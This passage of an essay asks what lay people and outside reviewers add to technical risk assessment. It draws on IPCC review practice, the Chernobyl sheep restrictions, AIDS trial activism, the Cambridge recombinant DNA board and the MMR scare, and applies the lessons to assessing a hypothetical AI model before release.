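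Writing 0.45% into law would be a mistake. As in the survey about human extinction, the wording may have affected the answers, and some respondents may have reacted to the word "catastrophe" without weighing the numbers. They might have given the same answer for a reduction from 5% to 4%, which would imply a threshold of 0.1%. Respondents also lose nothing by choosing a ten-year delay in a survey, whereas the father in the earlier example would suffer from a real one. The answers are much better evidence that many people want a cautious standard than of any exact figure.

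The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title, which compares experts' estimates of AI risk with the safety of flying, also needs careful interpretation. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the ratio implies 600,000 deaths a year from AI, which Noetel compares to five large airliners crashing every day. AI isn't killing people at that rate. The figure seems to come from spreading a small chance of an enormous disaster by 2100 evenly over the years. That makes sense for someone who counts only expected deaths, but Slovic's research suggests that most people would see a daily plane crash and a possible catastrophe as very different risks.

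Thompson, one of the researchers on the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, similarly went from numbers to values when he told MIT Sloan that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. He may well be right, but that is a judgement about what to tolerate, and the 272 experts have no more authority to make it than the 933 Australians do.

The Australians surveyed didn't agree with each other either. If half would refuse a 1% risk in return for enormous benefits, up to half might accept it. A government that set the limit at 1% would overrule many people however it justified the number, and it would need to give them a better reason than a survey average.

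## What does IPCC practice show about open review?

One alternative to a survey is to have governments represent their citizens. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, works partly this way. Its volunteer scientists assess published climate research rather than doing new research for the IPCC, outside experts comment on their drafts, and nearly 200 governments agree on the wording of the summaries. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies, so anyone can check whether a particular comment made a report more accurate.

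### From outline to summary

An IPCC report starts with an outline drafted at a "scoping meeting". Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments, the panel's elected scientific leaders, and observer organisations such as UN agencies and non-governmental groups nominate people to attend. The organisers should consider including experts "with a background from relevant stakeholder and user groups", so even the provision for stakeholders refers to experts. Governments then agree the scope and outline, which gives them real power over what the report covers. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel".

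The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. Each group's leaders choose its authors, mostly from nominations, and may include people from industry and non-profit organisations (IPCC, 2024). According to the IPCC, 41% of the physical science group's authors in the sixth assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition.

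Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. The authors revise it, and then experts and governments get at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who cannot be among its authors or reviewers. They check that the authors consider every substantive comment. The authors reply to each one in writing but don't have to accept it.

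Finally, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the UN and the IPCC commissioned from an organisation of science academies, notes that these sessions commonly end in an all-night meeting. This favours people with stamina and countries with large delegations. Governments have less control over the full report, which they accept without discussing every line.

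The IPCC finished its sixth assessment, the latest complete one, in 2023. The comment counts below come from the IPCC (2024), and the author numbers for the second and third groups come from the Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*.

| Volume | Authors | Comments on first draft | Comments on second draft | Final government comments | Total comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 234 | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
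| Impacts and adaptation | 270 | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Cutting emissions | 278 | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis of all three | – | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |

In total, the IPCC received 206,478 review comments. For the physical science volume alone, it counted 1,891 individual expert reviewers and 47 governments. If each comment on that volume's first two drafts had taken one author ten minutes, and the 234 authors had split the work evenly, each would have spent about 53 hours on comments, on top of writing the report.

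### Who may review a draft?

The IPCC accepts everyone who registers as a reviewer, except those who show no relevant qualification, and describes the review as "essentially open to all through a self-declaration of expertise". It also warns that having been a reviewer doesn't make someone an expert. Many of the climate bloggers whom Ravetz welcomed as extended peers could probably have registered.

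In practice, the requirements for reviewers are stricter. The IPCC's *WGI First Order Draft Mini Guide for the Expert Reviewers* (2026) covers the first review of the seventh assessment, scheduled for 10 August to 2 October this year. Reviewers need scientific, technical or socioeconomic expertise. They must write in English, stay within the approved outline, and let the IPCC publish their names and affiliations. The IPCC wants them to point out gaps, suggest missing papers with full citations, and check that claims of confidence match the evidence.

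A hypothetical shepherd in Nepal who has watched a glacier shrink for 40 years has experience-based expertise on it and a large stake in what happens to it. To take part in the review, she would have to find the registration page, read a long technical draft in English, and cite literature to support her comments where she could. Her stake alone wouldn't qualify her as a reviewer. Nepal's government can comment on her behalf, but it sends a single set of comments on the whole report, and it may know little about her valley.

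The IPCC's review is open to a very large number of specialists and a few determined outsiders. This is much closer to Collins and Evans, who would admit anyone with relevant knowledge, than to Funtowicz and Ravetz, who would admit anyone with a stake. Affected lay people have formal power only through their governments, which also consider oil industries, budgets and elections.

Open review also doesn't draw the most comments on the places where people are most exposed to climate change. The InterAcademy Council's count for the 2007 report on impacts shows that the small islands chapter received the fewest comments of the eight regional chapters, with 1,023 from experts and governments over two drafts. The chapter on Australia and New Zealand received 2,108. The small islands chapter may have been shorter or had less research to argue about, but some of the gap probably reflects where climate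 scientists live and who has time to review.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in the Asia chapter of that 2007 report. The chapter gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. According to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The chapter's source was a 2005 report by the conservation charity WWF, not a peer-reviewed paper.

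The InterAcademy Council used the published comments to work out how the claim got through review. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. In the second draft, David Saltz, from a desert research institute at Ben-Gurion University, noticed the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors left the text unchanged and noted, "Missed to clarify this one".

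Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and referred the authors to several papers. One reported that many glaciers there had grown in the late 1990s. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version. An IPCC staff member complained that a whole section had only one reference, and the authors added more. In its comments on the draft summary, the Indian government called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxes from the summary and shortened its regional statements, but the chapter still gave the 2035 date. The media reported the error in January 2010.

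No reviewer supplied the correct date, but several noticed that something was wrong. Saltz's comment is the most relevant to lay participation because it required no knowledge of glaciers. The retired bus driver could have spotted the contradiction if he had read the page. Fowler's comment was more informative, but it required years of research on the region's climate.

The earlier calculation, in which an extra reader raised the chance that somebody notices a flaw, left out what happens next:

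P(error corrected) = P(someone notices) × P(the authors act, given that someone notices)

Opening a review to more people could make a report less accurate even if no reviewer gives bad advice. As an invented example, suppose a small group of reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing an error, and the authors act on 80% of what the reviewers notice. The authors then correct 48% of errors. If a much larger group has an 80% chance of noticing an error, but the authors are so busy that they act on only half of the valid comments, they correct 40%.

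Something like this may have happened with the glacier claim. Experts sent 526 comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter, and the InterAcademy Council identified two that bore directly on the false claim. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the council's review, blamed the authors for not paying enough attention to the reviewers. He suggested that they may have been overwhelmed but admitted he was speculating, according to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*.

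One famous mistake is weak evidence about review in general. It became famous because the reviewers failed to get it corrected, and mistakes fixed in a draft don't make the news. A better test would be to take a random sample of the published comments, count how many corrected a real error, and check how many of those came from non-specialists. The IPCC's archive would make this fairly easy.

### What did the InterAcademy Council recommend?

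The InterAcademy Council thought the process had worked well overall, but that Review Editors should use their authority more. In its view, the glacier claim survived because the authors hadn't considered good comments carefully and the Review Editors hadn't made them do so. It also blamed the authors for not checking the WWF report properly.

Its main remedy was to sort the comments. Soon after each review closes, the Review Editors would write a summary of the most significant issues. The authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore comments on spelling and style. The US National Research Council, which had recently adopted a similar system, requires written replies only on the most significant issues and on substantive points where the authors made no change.

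This is sensible, but whoever does the sorting could miss an important comment. Saltz's was only two short sentences and might have looked like a complaint about wording. A good Review Editor would ask whether each comment, if correct, would change a conclusion. By that test, Saltz's comment was one of the most important on the chapter.

The InterAcademy Council also pointed out that Review Editors aren't independent, because the leaders responsible for a working group's report choose them. It said the IPCC could appoint a separate group of experts to oversee the review or hire an outside scientific body, though it wasn't sure which body could take on such a large job.

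Many people who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire supported open review. Some governments had already shown the second draft to their national experts and other interested parties. Respondents liked the wider range of views but worried that journalists would publish conclusions early, or that campaigners would overwhelm the authors with comments. Some wanted reviewers to support their objections with evidence or citations. That requirement would discourage mass commenting, but would also make it harder for non-experts such as the shepherd to take part.

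The IPCC has followed only part of this advice. For the current review, it tells reviewers not to send spelling corrections, but it still promises a response to every comment. Comments have more than doubled, from about 90,000 on the fourth assessment to 206,478 on the sixth.

### Forty messages to a Dutch agency

A Dutch audit went further than the IPCC by inviting anyone to report errors, whether or not they claimed expertise. The Dutch parliament asked for the investigation after the media reported the glacier error and the 2007 report's overstatement of how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The environment minister assigned it to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL).

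PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) examined 32 summary conclusions about the regional effects of climate change, and tried to trace each one back through the chapters to the original research. PBL found no significant errors, but one conclusion contained a minor inaccuracy. It put the number of Africans whom climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020 at 75 to 250 million, when the correct range was 90 to 220 million. In seven conclusions, PBL couldn't adequately trace some of the information to its source.

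PBL also found one new significant error in the chapters themselves, a projected fall of 50 to 60% in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off west Africa. The research actually described a fall of 50 to 60% in extreme winds and sea turbulence, with some unquantified effects on anchovies. An attentive amateur might have caught this, but only by looking up the paper and reading it closely.

The public sent 40 responses to PBL's website, and PBL (2010) counted three (7.5%) as directly relevant to its analysis. The website was probably worthwhile if even one response identified a real error, because 40 messages take very little time to read. PBL recommended that the IPCC set up its own public website for reporting possible errors.

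We can't tell from the count how many of the three correspondents were right, or whether they were lay people. Most of the audit's findings must have come from PBL's staff, who checked sources and questioned the IPCC's authors. This is close to a fair comparison between participation and extra specialist work, and it favours the specialists, but the staff spent months on the job while the public contributed almost for free.

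The audit has other limits. It covered eight of the report's 44 chapters, as the IPCC (2010) noted when it welcomed the findings. PBL's staff had contributed to several IPCC assessments, so it wasn't a complete outsider, although a commission of the Dutch academy of sciences supervised the audit.

Members of the public are also more likely to notice some kinds of error than others. PBL's *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) observes that the errors journalists reported at the time, both acknowledged and disputed, were fairly easy for the general public to understand. An error about a glacier vanishing or a country flooding makes a good headline, but a faulty assumption deep in a climate model could matter far more and prompt no messages from the public.

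PBL's most important criticism was about a value judgement. The highest-level summary mostly gave examples of harm from climate change, because the authors thought these were the most relevant to policymakers. The governments had implicitly endorsed this approach, but the report didn't clearly explain it. A reader who also wanted to know about benefits could have objected without disputing any of the numbers. PBL recommended one section on the full range of effects and another on the most important harms.

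### How does local knowledge reach the authors?

A non-expert such as a shepherd probably has the best chance of getting her knowledge into an IPCC report if someone else publishes it, because IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. They may use other material if they check its quality, and unpublished material if they can justify including it and reviewers can see it.

This "grey literature" matters more in some fields than in others. The InterAcademy Council cites an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's third assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and 36% of those on cutting emissions. The Council included reports from farmers' cooperatives in its examples of valuable sources that a strict rule would exclude. It also thought that Indigenous or traditional knowledge could help identify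 affordable, lasting ways to adapt.

The WWF report behind the 2035 date was also grey literature, so the rule that lets in a farmer's observations can also let in a charity's mistake. The InterAcademy Council wanted authors to evaluate such sources properly and label them, not exclude them. It found that the fourth assessment had seldom labelled them.

The IPCC's 2022 report on impacts recognised the value of Indigenous and local knowledge for understanding adaptation. But when such knowledge comes through a published paper, the researcher decides which questions to ask and what the answers mean. For example, a shepherd might say that the ice is "sick", meaning that the meltwater now arrives too late for the grass. A glaciologist might record this as a loss of thickness, and the shepherd would have no chance to correct the mistake.

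IPBES, a similar intergovernmental panel for biodiversity, gives Indigenous peoples and local communities a more direct role. In 2017 its member governments adopted a formal approach to Indigenous and local knowledge, and it has a task force for this work. Its authors hold workshops with these communities when they plan an assessment and again when they have drafts to discuss. A shepherd, for example, could tell the authors during planning that they were asking about the wrong thing, and could tell them after reading a draft that they had misunderstood her.

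IPBES's approach is better than the IPCC's for learning what local people know. But it reaches only the few who attend, and governments approve IPBES's summaries line by line, as they do the IPCC's. It is also unclear whether the approach makes the reports more accurate than spending the same money on more ecologists would have. The case for it is strongest for facts that only residents could have observed, such as when a stream used to run dry before anyone installed a gauge.

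In its guide to reviewers for the seventh assessment, the IPCC includes "knowledge systems" in the expertise it seeks, alongside tools and methods for studying the climate. This could encourage people who work with Indigenous knowledge to register. But the IPCC still asks reviewers to have expertise and to comment in English, so the change does little for people who have the knowledge but not the qualifications.

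### How far does the climate analogy go?

The IPCC's closest AI counterpart is the UN's scientific panel on AI rather than a company's assessment of one model. Comparing the IPCC with Larch's company is still useful because the differences show which parts of open review depend on conditions the company can't easily meet.

The most important difference is who has the evidence. Fowler could refer the glacier authors to papers in scientific journals, and in 2010 the InterAcademy Council could read two such papers and confirm that they cast doubt on the claim. To check Larch's 25% endorsement rate, a reviewer would need the test conversations, which belong to the company. Without them, a reviewer can find a contradiction in the text, as Saltz did, but can't tell which statement is true.

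Most of what IPCC authors read has already been peer reviewed, at least in the physical sciences, so IPCC reviewers are checking a summary of work that other people have checked. Larch's reviewers might be the first outsiders to see the results, in which case there would be more mistakes left to find. That strengthens the case for outside review, but it also means that reviewers would have to examine the tests as well as the report.

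The IPCC's timetable would also be too slow for Larch's company, which wants to release the model in eight weeks. The IPCC's first review alone normally takes that long. Its two rounds take at least 14 weeks even if the first is cut to the six-week minimum, and that excludes time for writing and revising. A company that copied the whole procedure could easily have replaced a model before finishing the assessment.

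The assessors' incentives also differ. IPCC authors are volunteers from many countries and institutions, and no single one of them owns the result, whereas Larch's assessors work for a company that will earn money if they find the risks acceptable. The InterAcademy Council was uneasy that the leaders of an IPCC working group choose their own Review Editors. It would be much more worrying if Larch's company chose the people who decide whether it has answered its critics.

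The IPCC also aims to inform policy without prescribing it, so it might estimate the damage from two degrees of warming but wouldn't declare that damage acceptable. An assessment of Larch ends with the decision that matters most for a model, which is whether to release it. The IPCC's experience therefore provides useful evidence on checking facts, but almost none on whether affected people should help set a risk threshold.

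Some of the IPCC's methods would still transfer well. It keeps a large review confidential by making reviewers promise not to quote or share the drafts, then publishes everything when the report is finished. That would be safe enough for the count of delusional replies, though not for instructions on making a virus. Publishing the comments and answers would be useful even if the company rejected most of the comments. The InterAcademy Council needed the authors' note about Saltz's comment to show that the problem was a comment nobody acted on rather than a lack of reviewers.

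Outsiders can also check claims about AI more easily than claims about climate, because anyone with access to a released chatbot can try to reproduce a failure, while almost nobody can rerun a climate model at home. The Dutch website might work better for Larch than it did for the IPCC, because the woman who maintains the council's computers could send a demonstration and not just an opinion. Such a site would be useful for delusions and unauthorised logins, which the company can reduce by changing the model, but of little use against an epidemic, because the first convincing report might come from a hospital after people had fallen ill.

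## What happened when lay people helped assess other technical risks?

Most people who comment on IPCC drafts are specialists, so the IPCC's record is weak evidence about what people without scientific training can add. Three older disputes, about radioactive sheep, AIDS drugs and genetic engineering, are better evidence. Lay people improved something in each dispute, though not always what they are famous for improving.

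### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British hills. On 13 May, government scientists found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, by radiation protection specialist Anne Nisbet (2026), counts about 9,000 restricted farms across the UK and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

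The three-week forecast was sensible if the scientists were right about the soil. A lamb loses half its caesium about every 12 days. On clean grass, a lamb at 1,500 would drop below the limit in about a week and to roughly 450 after three. The scientists expected the grass to become clean because caesium binds to clay. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and plant roots keep taking it up, so the lambs kept eating it. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* confirms that the official advice relied on studies of lowland farm soils. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

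The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the Cumbrian farmers and reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said the lambs would reduce it to a desert within days. Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect grazing sheep. They fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots. The farmers warned that fell sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

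Farmers also saw how rough the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the operator tested them again. The counter has to stay against the sheep's backside, which is difficult because sheep jump about.

But the farmers didn't find the scientists' biggest mistake, which was about soil chemistry. That mistake became clear over the next two years because the contamination did not fall. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government at the time, but that its advisers paid more attention to physics than to ecology. If the ecologists were right, an upland ecologist would have corrected the forecast, and the farmers would have corrected the grazing advice and the bentonite trial.

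The farmers were less reliable about where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, because the worst contamination lay close to it and because the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire there in 1957. Scientists replied that the caesium's isotopic "fingerprint" ruled out Sellafield as the source. Caesium-134 decays faster than caesium-137, so old caesium from Sellafield contains about ten parts caesium-137 to one part caesium-134, while fresh caesium from Chernobyl contains about two to one. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reason to doubt the official account, but those who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were also wrong.

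Relations improved slowly, as farmers helped to monitor their own sheep and got to know scientists who worked locally. Nisbet thinks this cooperation was essential to ending the restrictions, but her account also shows its limits. For the first 20 years of the restrictions, the farmers and the other groups involved overwhelmingly preferred to keep testing every sheep, partly because this reassured shoppers. The policy changed because of a new calculation by specialists, who estimated that even people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, far below the reference level of 1. The government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, after 26 years.

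### AIDS activists and clinical trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, American AIDS activists changed how scientists run experiments. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how the activists made themselves credible to researchers and officials.

The dispute centred on AZT, the first drug approved for AIDS. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in September 1986 a senior US health official said AZT held great promise for prolonging some patients' lives. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it early the next year. In the trial behind that decision, 19 people taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. Most researchers wanted later trials to follow a similar model, giving some patients a placebo, admitting only patients who met narrow criteria, and forbidding most other medicines so that nothing else could explain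 the result.

The activists knew what patients did in such trials. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, and some shared pills with friends in the other group. Others lied about which medicines they took so that they could enrol.

This mattered for accuracy as well as for compassion. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 10%. If a third of the placebo group secretly take the drug and a third of the drug group don't take it, the measured death rates will be about 17% and 13%. The apparent benefit shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 3, and researchers would need roughly nine times as many patients to detect it reliably. Loosening a trial's rules could therefore make its results more accurate if patients were willing to follow the looser rules but evaded the strict ones.

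The activists taught themselves virology and trial design, and won seats on the committees that planned federal trials. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Some statisticians were already arguing that trials should resemble ordinary medical practice, and the activists strengthened their side of the scientific debate.

By then the leading activists were no longer really lay people. They had added formal knowledge to their experience-based expertise, and Epstein describes tensions between them and activists who had not. They were not always right. Many had campaigned for faster access to drugs on less evidence. In 1993 Concorde, a European trial with more than 1,700 participants, found that people without symptoms who started AZT immediately lived no longer than those who waited. The following year the Treatment Action Group, a leading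 activist organisation, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving another drug, saquinavir.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The closest of these cases to frontier AI is the dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The feared harm hadn't happened, so nobody had experience of it.

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research with "P3" containment, the second strictest of four levels. Scientists disagreed about whether an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. On 23 June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released safety guidelines for the research it funded. On the same day the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had been comparing the research to Frankenstein, held a hearing about the laboratory before the city council. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports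 that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a board to examine the hazards.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought it would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He also rejected a board of biologists because, in his view, they had already made up their minds and some had an interest in doing the research. He instead chose residents "from different walks of life", including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The last two knew a good deal about how illness spreads, so the board had more expertise than its reputation suggests.

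The board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt. In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council passed these rules 9–0 the next month.

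The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required experiments at the P3 containment level to use a weakened strain of bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were living in workers' intestines. The city banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and could fine offenders $200 a day.

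The board's chairman told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that these rules came from other groups' reports, and that the weakened-strain rule came from a University of Michigan study. The members had heard specialists disagree and chose the precautions that seemed worth the trouble. Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the weakened-strain rule was strict enough for the most dangerous class of experiment. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed.

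The board was probably right to let the research continue. Hundreds of experiments over the next few years showed no sign of harm to people or the environment, and some of the extra precautions may have been unnecessary. But this outcome is a weak test of the board's judgment, because a board that approved everything would also have been right. The members' main contribution was the value judgment about how much proof to demand.

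Their decision also lasted. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge despite its strict rules, partly because the argument there was over and neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. When another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in next-door Somerville, which had no such rules, about 200 residents came to a meeting and the city refused a permit. A comparison of two cities can't show that the board made the difference, especially as the Genetics Institute arrived five years after Harvard's proposal. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), a former councillor and a co-founder of Biogen both credit the public process with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. They may be right, but the councillor became a biotech property developer, so both benefited from the outcome they praise.

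The best example of local knowledge came when the city later reconvened the board to consider Biogen's plans. The inquiry found that many homes and businesses near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen said it would sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. Scheffler also reports that in June 1982 one of the company's technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

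Residents could help work out where an engineered bacterium would go if it escaped, though they couldn't estimate the chance that it would be dangerous. The same division could apply to Larch. A hospital porter may know that the doors of the isolation ward don't close properly, even though he doesn't know how much Larch would help someone make a virus.

### The parents who blamed the MMR vaccine

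Parents of autistic children also had first-hand experience, and some were certain that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused the autism. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor in London, and his colleagues described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems in the medical journal the *Lancet*. For eight of them, the parents or a doctor had linked the start of behavioural symptoms to the vaccine. The share of young children in England who got the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned.

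The parents were wrong about the cause. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was 7% less common among those who were vaccinated, a difference that could be due to chance. The *Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that he had acted dishonestly. He had also taken money from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers.

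Timing can explain why honest parents came to believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism. British children have their first dose at around 13 months, and the signs of autism often become noticeable in the second year of life. Suppose 600,000 children a year have the vaccine, 1% of them are autistic, and a third of those first show signs in the following 12 months. Even if the vaccine has no effect, about 167 families a year will notice the signs within a month of the injection, and the connection will look obvious to each of them.

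Publicity also changed what parents remembered. *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (Andrews and colleagues, 2002) compared children who had lost skills and were diagnosed before the MMR scare with those diagnosed after it. Parents of the children diagnosed after the scare more often recalled the problems beginning shortly after vaccination.

The parents were as sincere as the farmers, and knew their children as well as the farmers knew their sheep. The main difference is in what they were claiming:

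| Claim | What it takes to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced fell sheep will lose condition | Watching the sheep | Right |
| Patients in the trial are sharing pills | Asking them in confidence, or testing their blood | Right |
| Old sewers near the site leak | Inspecting the pipes | Right |
| The caesium came from Sellafield and not Chernobyl | Measuring isotopes | Partly right |
| The vaccine caused my child's autism | Comparing many vaccinated and unvaccinated children | Wrong |

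Lay people were right about things they could see for themselves but did worse on claims about hidden causes. For example, no family can observe what would have happened to their vaccinated child without the vaccine. Hearing from a thousand more families with the same experience wouldn't help, because they would all lack that comparison.

By this test, the peer support worker can reliably describe how slowly his delusion developed, but he can't tell from his own life or the lives of the people he supports whether chatbots make psychosis more common.

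The suspicion of several families was a good reason to look at the data, and scientists in several countries did. Experts were also responsible for the scare, since a doctor started it and a leading journal published his paper. The damage came from treating the parents' suspicion as a finding before anyone had tested it, and from continuing to believe it after the tests had failed to support it.

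### Why famous cases overstate the benefit

The Cumbrian farmers and the AIDS activists appear often in books about science and the public. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a hostile review of one such book, notes that its authors seemed to treat Wynne's study as their model. These cases became famous because they make a good story, in which the lay people were right and the experts arrogant. Few sociologists write up cases in which local people object to an experiment and turn out to be mistaken. The MMR scare is well known, but people usually discuss it as an example of misinformation rather than public participation.

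An invented example shows how much selective publication could matter. Suppose lay people and specialists disagree about the facts in 100 cases, and the lay people are right in 20. If researchers publish half of the cases where the lay people were right but only 5% of the others, readers will find ten successes and four failures and conclude that lay people are right about 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

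Even 20% could justify listening if checking an objection takes little effort and missing a real problem could do serious harm. The scientists could have asked a few farmers about the fences in an afternoon. But 20% would be a poor reason to let the farmers overrule the scientists.

The famous cases also lack a fair comparison, so although the lay people helped, we don't know whether they helped more than the right specialist would have. An adviser on hill farming would probably have spotted the problem with the fences, and a city engineer could have described Cambridge's sewers.

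### What do the large reviews show?

One remedy is to collect as many cases as possible. Thomas Beierle of Resources for the Future, an American research institute, made the largest attempt in *The Quality of Stakeholder‐Based Decisions* (2002). He wanted to know whether stakeholders sacrifice good science to reach political deals. Researchers read 239 published case studies of public involvement in environmental decisions and coded each on more than 100 attributes, so that they could compare the cases statistically.

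In most cases, Beierle found evidence that stakeholders had adequate access to technical advice, improved the decision compared with the status quo, and added information, ideas or analysis. Groups that aimed for consensus scored higher on quality than groups that didn't. Beierle concluded there was little reason to worry about low-quality decisions.

However, the researchers scored what the case studies reported and didn't visit the rivers and forests to see whether the decisions had worked. If a case study's author admired a process and reported that residents had contributed valuable ideas, the coders had little basis for disagreeing. The cases were also a small selection from thousands, and authors probably prefer to write about processes that achieved something. Including many cases reduces the influence of two or three famous ones, but it doesn't correct for bias in what people publish.

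The study also compared the decisions with the status quo, not with what specialists could have achieved alone. Causation in the consensus result could run either way, because groups may agree more easily when the problem is simple or the evidence is clear. Agreement may also have made the process look better to whoever wrote the case study, as Coglianese warned about satisfied participants.

Six years later, a US National Research Council panel reviewed the wider evidence in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), including practitioners' experience, studies of many cases (Beierle's among them), and research on how groups make decisions. The panel concluded that public participation, when done well, improves both the quality and the legitimacy of decisions, and that the two tend to go together. It also warned that participation done badly can do more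 harm than good.

If people judge whether participation was "done well" partly by its results, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. The panel partly avoided this by describing good practice separately, for example as an agency being clear about its purpose, committing to use the results and funding the process properly. But the panel's definition of quality included identifying the concerns of everyone who might be affected. Inviting those people will nearly always improve that part of an assessment, whether or not its estimates become more accurate. The review is therefore good evidence that well-run participation makes assessments more complete, but much weaker evidence that it corrects their estimates.

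### Patients who review research

Medical research comes closer to a controlled comparison, because patients and scientists often judge the same documents. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US funder of studies that compare treatments, has included patients on its review panels since its first main round of grants in November 2012. *Engaging Patients and Stakeholders in Research Proposal Review* (Fleurence and colleagues, 2014) examined that round. In the first stage, 363 scientists scored 480 proposals. In the second, 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders, such as clinicians, scored the most promising proposals, met to discuss them, and then scored them again.

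The scientists' scores agreed little with those of the patients and other stakeholders before the discussion, but much more afterwards. Only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 when scientists reviewed them alone.

The patients may not be the reason for the other 12, because the second stage also had different scientists and a face-to-face discussion, and either could have changed the ranking. Only about 5% of proposals won funding, so a small change in score could also move one across the cutoff. To isolate the patients' effect, PCORI would have had to send the same proposals to a second panel with extra scientists in place of the patients.

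*Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (Forsythe and colleagues, 2018) looked at 1,312 later applications to PCORI. The scientists' ratings of technical merit before the meeting were the best predictor of every group's final scores, including the patients'. Patients' ratings of whether a study could improve care were also linked to its chances of funding. The patients seem to have had some influence on which questions were worth asking, while largely accepting the scientists' view of whether a study would work. This could be a sensible division of labour, or the patients may have felt unable to challenge the scientists on statistics.

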